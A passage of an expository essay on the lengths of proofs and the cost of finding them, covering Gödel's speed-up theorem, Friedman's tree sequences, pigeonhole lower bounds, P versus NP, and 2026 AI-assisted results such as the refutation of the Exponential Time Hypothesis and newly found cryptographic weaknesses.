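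A superhuman AI mathematician could also find contradictions in proposed axioms. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed a very strong large cardinal axiom, and within a few years Kenneth Kunen proved that it is inconsistent with ZFC. If a system much better than Kunen spent years looking for a contradiction in the axioms for Woodin cardinals and found none, that would not prove them consistent, but we would have more reason to trust them than we do now.

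The system could not prove from nothing that those axioms are true, or even consistent. If they are consistent, Gödel's second theorem implies that proving so requires a further assumption. For ZFC with Woodin cardinals, the obvious way to prove consistency is to assume a still larger cardinal, which is harder to justify than the original axioms.

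## Theorems whose shortest proofs are too long

Even when the axioms settle a statement, every proof from them may be too long to write down. Logicians can construct such statements. Let S be the sentence "PA has no proof of S with fewer than a million symbols". Gödel's method of numbering texts turns S into a statement of arithmetic.

1. Suppose PA had a proof of S with fewer than a million symbols. PA could check that proof, so it would also prove that S has a short proof, which is the negation of S. PA would then be inconsistent.
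2. If PA is consistent, S therefore has no proof that short, and S is true.
3. Only finitely many texts have fewer than a million symbols. PA can go through them and confirm that none is a proof of S. The record of this check is itself a proof of S in PA.

PA therefore proves S, but every proof has at least a million symbols, about the length of two novels. If we replace "a million" in S with "10¹⁰⁰", the new sentence is hardly any longer, but nobody could write out a proof of it.

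PA does have a short proof that S is provable. If S is false, it has a proof with fewer than a million symbols, and if S is true, the check in step 3 proves it. This is Parikh's construction, mentioned at the start. PA has no quick way to get from "S has a proof" to S, but adding a reflection axiom, under which whatever PA proves is true, allows this in one step. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent also works, because steps 1 and 2 then become a short proof of S.

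The check in step 3 is far longer than it needs to be. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) reviews results on a closely related statement, "PA has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols". Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that PA needs at least n^ε symbols to prove this, for some fixed ε above zero. Pudlák also showed that some fixed power of n is enough, because PA can define truth for formulas up to a given length and then prove that every line of a short proof is true. He later improved the upper bound to a constant multiple of n, and the lower bound to nearly that.

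### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936 Gödel announced a general theorem of this kind. Let Z₀ be PA, let Z₁ be a theory that also covers sets of whole numbers, let Z₂ add sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of Z₀ has a proof of k steps in Z₁, but every proof of it in Z₀ takes more than f(k) steps. The same holds for each later pair of consecutive theories.

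Gödel counted steps, not symbols, and never published a proof of his claim about proof lengths. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved versions that count symbols. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's claim. He also showed that the stronger theory can prove certain statements in a fixed number of steps, while the weaker theory can prove each of them but no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them.

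The version that measures proof length in symbols follows from the undecidability of provability. Let A be the statement that PA is consistent, and let PA⁺ be PA with A as an extra axiom.

1. For every statement φ, PA⁺ has a short proof of "A or φ", because A is an axiom. We can calculate its length from φ.
2. Suppose some computable function f limited the speed-up, so that every theorem of PA with a PA⁺ proof of k symbols had a PA proof of at most f(k) symbols.
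3. We could then find out whether PA proves "A or φ" by checking every text up to a length that we can calculate.
4. PA proves "A or φ" exactly when φ follows from PA together with the axiom that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem this odd theory is consistent if PA is, and no algorithm decides provability in a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic. So f does not exist.

A theory with a richer vocabulary can shorten proofs even if it proves nothing new about the original subject. Von Neumann–Gödel–Bernays set theory adds "classes", collections too large to be sets, and proves exactly the same theorems about sets as ZF. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (Daoud and Pakhomov, 2026) cites Pudlák's result that some of these theorems have proofs so much shorter with classes that the length in ZF grows like a tower of 2s.

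### Long sequences of trees

The statements so far are about proofs, but Friedman found an example in combinatorics, starting from a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1960. A tree here has a root and branches that may divide. One tree fits inside another if we can match each of its vertices to a different vertex of the other so that wherever two branches part, their counterparts part at the matching vertex. Kruskal proved that in any infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree fits inside a later one.

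Friedman's finite version limits the size of the trees. For a given number c, the first tree in a sequence has at most c vertices, the second at most c + 1, and so on, and no tree may fit inside a later one. For c = 3, the maximum length is five trees. One such sequence starts with a root that has two branches, followed by chains of four, three and two vertices, and then a single vertex. It must stop there because a single vertex fits inside every tree.

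In *Integer Thresholds in FFF*, Friedman (2006) estimated that the maximum for c = 4 is well under 100. For c = 5, it is so large that any proof in PA that a maximum exists has at least A(10) symbols, where A is the Ackermann function. A(10) is far larger than an exponential tower of a million 10s. But the same statement has a proof of at most 10,000 symbols in ACA, which extends PA with sets of whole numbers defined by arithmetical formulas.

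Labeling the vertices makes the numbers larger still. Each vertex gets one of three labels, the labels must match when one tree fits inside another, and the i-th tree has at most i vertices. Friedman calls the maximum length of such a sequence TREE[3]. *Sigma01/optimal/size* (Friedman 2006) shows that any proof in ACA₀ + Π¹₂-BI that TREE[3] exists has at least 2^[1000] symbols, where 2^[1000] is a tower of a thousand 2s. This theory is much stronger than PA and includes a powerful form of induction along infinite orderings.

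He sketched the argument for six labels in *Clarification of Smith Article* (2006):

1. Suppose the theory had a proof, shorter than the bound, that a maximum exists. Let x be the number that encodes this proof. From the proof we can extract a decreasing sequence of ordinals at least as long as that maximum.
2. We can turn these ordinals into trees with two of the labels, so that no tree fits inside a later one. The trees are too big to start a permitted sequence, since the i-th may have about 2^(1000x) + i vertices.
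3. We therefore put a very long sequence of other trees in front of them, using the remaining labels. By the time it ends, the size limit has risen far enough.
4. The combined sequence is permitted, and it is longer than the maximum, which is a contradiction.

Kruskal's theorem has a proof of a few pages, which can be formalised in both ZFC and Lean. The theorem implies that TREE[3] exists, so a mathematician who uses the standard axioms doesn't need the long proof.

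### Arithmetic with addition only

Presburger arithmetic is the theory of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger showed in the late 1920s that an algorithm can decide every statement in it, so neither undecidability nor independence arises. Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every decision procedure and every large enough n, the procedure takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentence of length n. Rabin relied on this theorem in his 1974 address. The same bound applies to the length of proofs in any complete axiom system whose axioms are easy to recognise. If c were one tenth and the bound held at n = 100, some true sentence of 100 symbols would have no proof shorter than 2¹⁰²⁴ symbols, or about 10³⁰⁸.

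The difficulty comes from how much a short sentence can express. Addition alone can't define multiplication in general, but it can define multiplication by numbers up to a limit. Given a formula for multiplying by numbers up to some m, we can build one for numbers up to m², because every number up to m² is a product of two numbers up to m, plus a remainder. Starting from 2, the limit rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after ten rounds it is 2¹⁰²⁴. A standard trick lets each new formula use the previous one only once, which keeps the formulas short, so short sentences can describe very long computations.

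Daoud and Pakhomov show that the length of a theorem's shortest proof can depend heavily on the choice of axioms. Their example is the family of sentences "every number can be divided, with a remainder, by every positive number up to 2^(2^i)". With induction as an axiom scheme, these sentences have proofs of length polynomial in i. A different set of axioms proves exactly the same theorems but replaces induction with a separate axiom for each prime p, listing the possible remainders on division by p. Any proof of the sentence for i from these axioms must use the axiom for a prime above 2^(2^(i−1)). The axiom for p has length greater than p, so the proof has length greater than 2^(2^(i−1)). Daoud and Pakhomov also show that every true sentence has a proof from these axioms of at most triple exponential length.

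Changing the axioms cannot remove Fischer and Rabin's bound for all sentences at once. The bound applies even to ZFC, assuming that ZFC proves nothing false about addition. Guessing and checking a ZFC proof would be a decision procedure of the kind their theorem covers, so some true sentences about addition have only enormous proofs in ZFC. These sentences may differ from one set of axioms to another, since we can add any particular true sentence as an axiom and prove it in one line. Most applications do not need sentences with such long proofs. Lean has a command called *omega* that quickly proves many simple facts about addition.

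### Eleven pigeons in ten holes

Propositional logic is simpler still, because a formula has finitely many variables and each is true or false. If eleven pigeons each sit in one of ten holes, two of them share a hole. To express this, let pᵢⱼ mean that pigeon i is in hole j, which gives 110 variables. We can write the opposite claim as 561 clauses:

- 11 clauses say that each pigeon is in some hole: pᵢ₁ or pᵢ₂ or … or pᵢ,₁₀.
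- 550 clauses say that no two pigeons share a hole. There are 55 pairs of pigeons and 10 holes, and each clause has the form "not pᵢⱼ or not pₖⱼ".

The clauses cannot all be true, but a table of every combination of values would have 2¹¹⁰ rows, or about 10³³.

Resolution is a proof system with one rule: from "A or x" and "B or not x", infer "A or B". A refutation ends with the empty clause, which is false. For two pigeons and one hole, the clauses are p₁₁, p₂₁ and "not p₁₁ or not p₂₁". Resolving the first with the third gives "not p₂₁", and resolving that with the second gives the empty clause. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with the number of holes. A computer can handle ten holes, but for a large enough number no computer could write the refutation out.

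The difficulty disappears if we can define new variables. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed how to remove one pigeon and one hole at a time. If another pigeon is in hole 10, we move it to the hole that pigeon 11 occupies, and then remove pigeon 11 and hole 10. For each of the first ten pigeons and nine holes, we define

qᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ or (pᵢ,₁₀ and p₁₁,ⱼ).

If no two pigeons share a hole in the original arrangement, a few steps of logic show that no two share one in the new arrangement either. After nine rounds, two pigeons and one hole remain, so the pigeons must share it, which is a contradiction. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of holes.

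Without abbreviations, we would have to write each definition out in full. Each q contains three p's, so after nine rounds a single variable stands for a formula with 3⁹ = 19,683 occurrences of the original variables, and this number triples with each extra hole. In 1987 Samuel Buss avoided this growth by using formulas to count the pigeons, as a person would. His proofs have polynomial length and use a *Frege system*, an ordinary textbook proof system in which a line can be any formula built from "and", "or" and "not".

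### Where strong bounds are missing

Cook and Reckhow asked whether any propositional proof system has short proofs for every valid formula, where "short" means polynomial in the formula's length. They proved that such a system exists if and only if NP = coNP. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the corresponding class for "no" answers. If P = NP, then NP = coNP, so a proof that every system needs long proofs for some formulas would also prove P ≠ NP. Nobody has found such a proof, so specialists try to prove lower bounds on proof length for stronger and stronger systems. *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (2026) describes progress as slow beyond the weak systems.

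After resolution, the next step was AC⁰-Frege, a Frege system restricted to formulas in which "and" and "or" alternate a fixed number of times. Krajíček (2026), in *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems*, recalls that exponential lower bounds are known for this system. The pigeonhole principle is also hard for it, essentially because such formulas express counting poorly. Setting most variables at random simplifies every line of a short proof so much that the proof cannot reach the conclusion.

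AC⁰[p]-Frege adds connectives that count true inputs modulo a prime p. With p = 2, for example, a connective can be true exactly when an odd number of its inputs are true. Setting some variables at random doesn't simplify a line that applies this connective to variables, because its value still depends on every variable that remains. Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky proved lower bounds for circuits with these gates in 1987 by approximating each gate with a low-degree polynomial. But the approximations contain errors, so a valid proof step may become invalid after we approximate its lines. Krajíček writes that the search for lower bounds in this system has gone on for more than thirty years.

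AI contributed to several advances on this problem in 2026. Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, studied resolution over parities, a proof system in which each line is a list of alternatives such as "x + y is odd or z + w is even". With substantial help from Claude and GPT models, he proved that this system needs very long refutations of a version of the pigeonhole principle in which each pigeon names its hole in binary. For 2³² holes (about 4.3 billion), his lower bound is more than e¹²⁸ lines, or about 10⁵⁵. Earlier exponential bounds applied only to proofs with restrictions on their depth or on how they reused steps. The main results have a Lean proof.

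Braun turns each line of a supposed short refutation into a low-degree polynomial by adding extra variables, then removes these variables by multiplying everything by one carefully chosen polynomial. This would give a low-degree derivation of that polynomial from the pigeonhole axioms, and he proves that no such derivation exists. Pang, in *A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials* (2026), extended the method to AC⁰[p]-Frege, but the lower bounds depend on very strong assumptions about the degree of polynomials needed to refute a formula.

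*Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (Conneryd, 2026) uses random formulas to satisfy those assumptions for depth-2 AC⁰[p]-Frege proofs. ChatGPT-6 Astra and ChatGPT-6.1 Sol conceived most of the proofs after suggestions from Conneryd. The paper also shows that Pang's method cannot give the corresponding result for greater depths with these formulas. The problem for the full system was still open when the paper came out on 30 October.

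No one has proved a superpolynomial lower bound for unrestricted Frege systems, or for extended Frege, which allows abbreviations. Even the bounds for weaker systems may be less informative than they look. Some of these systems have difficulty proving simple combinatorial principles such as the pigeonhole principle, while systems that can count do not. *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* raises the possibility that the known bounds hold only because of this difficulty.

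The 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP bears on the ideal proof system, a very strong system in which a refutation is an arithmetic circuit. *Efficient adversaries* (2026) notes that VP ≠ VNP implies that certain formulas have no short refutations in this system. But *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) points out that a further condition is needed to ensure that these formulas are unsatisfiable. Without it, they may be satisfiable and so have no refutation of any length, in which case the result would show nothing about long proofs.

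### How long actual proofs are

Heule and colleagues' 200-terabyte solution of the Pythagorean triples problem is one of the longest proofs ever produced. It is a propositional refutation like those above, with one variable for each number's colour. The team also published a 68-gigabyte compressed certificate from which a program can rebuild the whole proof.

By the usual estimate, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills 10,000 to 15,000 pages across hundreds of articles. Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon started a second version that they expected to take about 5,000 pages. Axiom's 2026 formalisation showed that AI can turn even a proof of this size into one a computer can check.

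The table compares these two proofs very roughly with the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whose length comes from Aaronson, and with Sernau's shortened version. The conversion uses 3,000 characters per page, 40 per line of Lean and one per byte. The Lean figures exclude Mathlib and the details that Lean fills in automatically.

| Proof | Published length | Approximate characters |
|---|---|---|
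| Riemann hypothesis, shortened Lean proof | 76,000 lines | 3 million |
| Finite simple groups, written by people | 15,000 pages | 45 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, first Lean proof | 17.4 million lines | 700 million |
| Pythagorean triples | 200 terabytes | 200 trillion |

A computer can store and check all of these. Even the largest is far smaller than Friedman's bounds or 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. The two entries for the Riemann hypothesis, posted five days apart, also show that a proof's published length may reveal little about the length of the shortest proof.

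AI-written proofs often leave room for shortening. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib. It measured how much shorter each proof could become if every repeated piece were proved once and reused, and what share of that reduction the proof already achieved. The share was 31% for OpenAI's proofs and 73% for Mathlib's. Intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Much of the extra length came from automated commands that write long stretches of proof. Among proofs that used no automation, the shares of the possible reduction achieved were closer, at 55% for OpenAI and 86% for Mathlib.

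Removing the lemmas from a proof can make it longer by a tower of exponentials, as Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed in 1979. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, suggest that an AI system could judge its new theorems and concepts partly by how much they shorten the rest of mathematics. A system that was good at this might prove theorems it couldn't reach if it had to write out every argument from the axioms.

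### What the bounds mean for open problems

A lower bound on proof length limits a superhuman AI mathematician only if it has to use the proof system to which the bound applies. It can avoid Haken's bound by counting and Friedman's by using ZFC. Gödel's theorem also applies to ZFC, so some theorems have proofs that are all too long to be feasible in ZFC but have short proofs from large cardinal axioms. Whether to accept such a short proof depends on how far we trust the extra axioms.

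Laver tables, which are multiplication tables with 2ⁿ rows and columns completely determined by a simple rule, may be a natural example. The first row of each table is periodic, and its period grows very slowly as the tables get larger. Richard Laver proved from an extremely strong large cardinal axiom that the period eventually exceeds every bound, so it must reach 32. Randall Dougherty showed that the first table with period 32, if there is one, is too large to describe without something like the Ackermann function. If such a table exists, calculating it would give a proof in ZFC, but nobody could write that proof out. There may also be a short ZFC proof that nobody has found.

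No one has shown that any famous open problem is provable in ZFC but only by an infeasibly long proof. Finite questions with little structure, such as whether White can force a win at chess, are more likely candidates. A large enough search would settle the chess question, but there are more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts on an 8 × 8 board is a draw with perfect play, examining only a tiny fraction of its roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions. A proof for chess might also skip most positions and still be too long to store. But nobody has proved that chess lacks a short proof, and a better mathematician might find a way to evaluate whole classes of positions at once.

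## The cost of finding a proof that exists

A proof can be short enough to write down and still be hard to find. A machine can always determine whether a statement in formal logic has a proof of at most n symbols, because there are only finitely many texts of that length. In a March 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how many steps the best machine would need in the hardest cases. If the number of steps grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, machines could completely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. We would pick an n so large that a longer proof would be of no use to us, and run the machine. Church and Turing's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns proofs of any length.

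### Why Gödel's question is NP-complete

Gödel's question belongs to NP, since a program can check a proposed proof of n symbols in polynomial time. (We give the machine n as a row of n strokes, so that "polynomial" means polynomial in n.) The question is also one of the hardest problems in NP. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently showed that a polynomial-time program can turn any instance of any problem in NP into an instance of SAT with the same answer. Problems in NP to which every NP problem can be converted in this way are *NP-complete*, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would show that P = NP.

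To show that Gödel's question is NP-complete for a consistent theory such as PA, it is enough to turn SAT into it:

1. Take a formula of length L with variables x₁, …, xₖ. Write the statement "there are numbers x₁, …, xₖ, each 0 or 1, that make the formula true", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
2. If such numbers exist, PA can prove the statement by substituting them and working out the result. The proof has at most, say, L³ symbols. (The exact power depends on the format.)
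3. If no such numbers exist, PA can refute the statement by going through all 2ᵏ cases. Since PA is consistent, it then has no proof of the statement of any length.
4. The statement therefore has a proof of at most L³ symbols exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

A fast algorithm for this yes-or-no question would also let us find the proofs. We try each symbol of the alphabet in turn, asking whether F has a proof of at most n symbols that begins with it. When the answer is yes, we keep that symbol and find the next one the same way. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, this takes at most 50n questions.

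### What P = NP would mean for mathematics

With a fast enough algorithm, a mathematician could enter a conjecture and receive a proof or a refutation whenever one of feasible length exists. Lowering the length limit n would reveal the shortest one. The algorithm could not settle statements that are independent of the axioms or whose proofs are all too long to be feasible.

However, a polynomial-time algorithm may still be too slow to be practical. Suppose a proof has 3 million characters, about as many as the shortened Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An algorithm that takes n² steps would need 9 × 10¹² steps, which takes two and a half hours at a billion steps per second. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps would need about 6 × 10⁶⁴, which would take about 10³⁹ years even on a machine a billion times faster. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports a similar point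 from the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

Levin also described an algorithm, now called *universal search*, that finds proofs as fast as any other program, up to a constant factor. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving each program of ℓ bits a fraction 4^−ℓ of the time. These fractions add to 1 because there are 2^ℓ programs of ℓ bits. Whenever a program prints a text, the search checks whether it is a proof of the statement. If some program of ℓ bits finds a proof in t steps, universal search finds one in about 4^ℓ · t steps, plus the time for checking.

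So if P = NP, we already have a polynomial-time algorithm for finding proofs, even if we never learn which program makes it work. But if that program has 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, the constant factor in the running time is about 10⁶⁰². A large language model consists of billions of numbers, so universal search would never reach one. AI companies find such programs by training, which isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

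### Finding short proofs in a weak system

Resolution, the simple proof system that needs very long proofs of the pigeonhole principle, has short refutations of other formulas. An algorithm that finds them quickly would be useful. A proof system is *automatable* if some algorithm always finds a proof in time polynomial in the lengths of the formula and its shortest proof.

Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP. Their argument turns the question of whether a formula F is satisfiable into a question about refuting another formula, G:

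1. The clauses of G describe a list of lines and require it to be a resolution refutation of F.
2. If F is satisfiable, no such refutation exists, and G has a short refutation. The values that satisfy F make each line of the supposed refutation true in turn, but its last line is the empty clause, which is false.
3. If F is unsatisfiable, G has no refutation shorter than exponential length. Proving this is the hard part.
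4. An algorithm that automated resolution would find the short refutation of G by a deadline we can calculate. If it finds nothing by then, F is unsatisfiable. It would therefore solve SAT in polynomial time.

The theorem also shows that even finding a refutation at most polynomially longer than the shortest one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. For Frege systems, the textbook systems that have short proofs of the pigeonhole principle, the evidence comes from factoring. Maria Luisa Bonet, Toniann Pitassi and Ran Raz showed around 2000 that an algorithm automating these systems could also factor certain products of two large primes. Most specialists think factoring is hard, but nobody has proved it.

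### Worst cases and the problems people choose

If P ≠ NP, every fast program for finding proofs fails to prove infinitely many statements that have short proofs. But as with undecidability, this implies nothing about any particular conjecture, because if the conjecture has a short proof, a program that just prints that proof is fast. The statements that a good program fails to prove could all be as contrived as the ones used to prove the halting theorem.

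Engineers rely on this gap between the worst case and the usual case. Programs called SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. Many of these formulas come from checking chip designs. A typical solver picks a value for one variable, works out what follows, and adds a new clause recording the cause whenever it reaches a contradiction. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the new clauses form a resolution refutation, so Haken's lower bound applies when the solver is given a pigeonhole formula. Such a solver can fail on a pigeonhole formula with a few hundred variables and succeed on a formula thousands of times larger from a chip design, because resolution can exploit the design's structure.

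Several long-open problems turned out in 2026 to have fairly short solutions. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slow algorithms for SAT must be. AI models refuted it in October. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a self-contained 18-page refutation, developed with extensive help from ChatGPT. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that its model found the core of its own refutation with 14 million output tokens (words or parts of words) and no human input.

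These successes show that some famous problems are far from the worst case, but not that most are, because we hear about the proofs a system finds and not the short ones it misses. Some of the many problems OpenAI's model failed to solve may have short proofs too.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT, but it would not determine how slow the best algorithm has to be. Researchers usually study this question for 3-SAT, where a formula is a list of clauses, each joining at most three variables or negated variables with "or". Trying every assignment to n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The best algorithm known in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to the problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of about 10³⁰.

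In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured a limit to such improvements. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps. A stronger version, SETH, is that no fixed improvement on 2ⁿ works for every k in k-SAT, where k is the maximum number of terms in a clause.

ETH was useful because it implied that many other problems are hard. An example is the independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a network with no two connected. Given a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, we draw a triangle for each clause, with one corner for each of its terms, and connect every x to every "not x". The formula is satisfiable exactly when we can choose m corners with no two connected. The network has only 3m points, so a much faster algorithm for independent set would give a much faster one for 3-SAT. (A lemma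 of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane deals with formulas that have many more clauses than variables.)

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or something stronger. One consequence of ETH was that no algorithm for finding k points in a network that are all connected to one another does much better in general than trying all groups of k.

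### The refutation

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that ETH is false. Anthropic released its own refutation the same day, and both companies' models had found their algorithms on 16 October. Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's theorem in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For every fixed k, an algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses in time

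(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where each O(…) allows for an unspecified constant factor. As n grows, log log n / √log n tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. Anthropic's algorithm achieves the same bound in n. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, which is still enough to refute ETH.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the square root comes from. Anthropic's method turns the counting problem into a sum over a network of K nodes in which every pair is connected. Each connection carries a string of bits, and each node has a table that assigns a number to every combination of strings on its connections. For each choice of strings, we multiply the K numbers from the tables, then add up the products. With three nodes,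 this means multiplying three matrices and adding up the diagonal of the result.

Computing the sum directly takes 2^S steps, where S is the total number of bits. The algorithm instead takes the condition that connected nodes agree on their shared string and rewrites it as a sum of simpler terms, some of them negative. It can then merge groups of nodes in fewer steps and repeat the process on the smaller network. Each additional level of this recursion squares the number of nodes K, which doubles log K, and divides the exponent per bit by about √2. The exponent per bit is therefore proportional to 1/√log K. The extra factor of log log n comes from the step that reduces the number of clauses.

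This improvement is far too slow to be useful. The exponent of the 1.307ⁿ algorithm is about 0.386n. Even ignoring the hidden constant, log log n / √log n (with logarithms to base 2) does not fall below 0.386 until n is about 2⁵⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes older ones on general formulas at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, or 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) with improvements. Majdoddin also proves that a broad class of algorithms built like Anthropic's cannot gain anything on general formulas below about 2^6,000 variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses.

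### What fell with the hypothesis and what did not

SETH is false as well, because it implies ETH. Problems that translate into 3-SAT with only a proportional increase in size now have algorithms faster than any fixed exponential. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists independent set among them.

In the Cluster Editing problem, we want to turn a network into separate groups, each with all its members connected to each other, by adding or removing at most k connections. Cao and Chen conjectured that the time needed grows more slowly than any exponential in k, and others refuted this assuming ETH is true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now proves the conjecture by turning any algorithm for 3-SAT into one for Cluster Editing.

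Many other problems in NP are unaffected. Fortnow points out that the refutation gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating the problem into 3-SAT takes too many variables. A similar obstacle arises when a solution has to be connected, as when choosing sites for a connected network. The natural formula records, for each of n points, a neighbour that leads back to a central point. Each record takes about log n bits, so the formula has about n log n variables. With that many variables, the new bound has an exponent of about n · √log n · log log n, which is worse than the exponent of n for trying all 2ⁿ sets of points.

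The failure of ETH also doesn't make its consequences false, as Fortnow notes; it only removes the reason researchers had given for them. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces that reason with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The paper proves that this hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because n log log n / √log n grows faster than n^(1−ε) for every fixed ε.

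Most of the old lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis in a slightly weaker form. The table gives three examples from Brunner and colleagues, with polynomial factors omitted. Here o(n) means any function that grows more slowly than every positive constant multiple of n.

| Problem | Running time ETH excluded | Running time SH excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^o(n) | 2^O(n^(1−ε)) |
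| A round trip through all n points of a network drawn without crossings | 2^o(√n) | 2^O(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Choosing one point from each of k rows of k points, so that all are connected | 2^o(k log k) | 2^O(k^(1−ε)) |

The result in the third row weakens the most, because the new hypothesis is too coarse to separate exponents that differ by a factor of log k. Brunner and colleagues also list even weaker hypotheses that could be used if this one is false.

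### Hardness assumptions as forecasts

The halting theorem proves that no algorithm of a certain kind exists, whereas ETH was a forecast that nobody would find one. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that we couldn't be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams had long disagreed. In the slides for his talk *On the Strong Exponential*, he said he believed SETH was false, called this a minority opinion, and joked that nobody would prove him wrong in his lifetime. OpenAI later asked him to help examine the proof that SETH is false.

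Two other popular assumptions failed in the same month. Anthropic found an algorithm that finds three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero in about n^1.9992 steps, disproving the assumption that no algorithm could take substantially fewer than n². The other was a similar assumption about shortest paths in networks. However, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. William Gasarch, who had believed all four assumptions, scored himself one out of four in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

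Gasarch's post includes notes from two years earlier on why he had believed the three that failed. Apart from his own opinion, the only evidence he listed was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and found none. This is evidence about those people and their methods, but weaker evidence about what a much better mathematician would find. He had a further reason to believe P ≠ NP because SAT is NP-complete, so people have tested P ≠ NP by working on thousands of different problems. It therefore deserves more confidence than the others. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that the refutation of ETH lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%. Researchers and AI companies are still looking for a proof of P ≠ NP.

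### Cryptography

The security of private messages and bank transfers also depends on forecasts of this kind. In the RSA system, a user multiplies two large secret primes p and q and publishes the product N along with another number e. Anyone can use these to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires a number d for which ed leaves remainder 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 5, q = 11 and e = 3, then d = 27 works, because 3 × 27 = 81 leaves remainder 1 on division by 40. Anyone who can factor N can find d as easily as the user can, so RSA is secure only if factoring is hard for numbers of the size used in practice.

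Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not rule out a new factoring algorithm that breaks RSA. Such a proof would concern the hardest instances of NP-complete problems, and most specialists doubt that factoring is NP-complete.

AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's July 2026 report of better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack broke a system in use. On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They informed the US government first, and have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They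 say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in use.

The companies also say that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and both plan to switch to them by mid-2027. But these standards also rest on hardness assumptions. One of them, ML-KEM, is secure only if it is hard to recover a secret from equations that contain small random errors.

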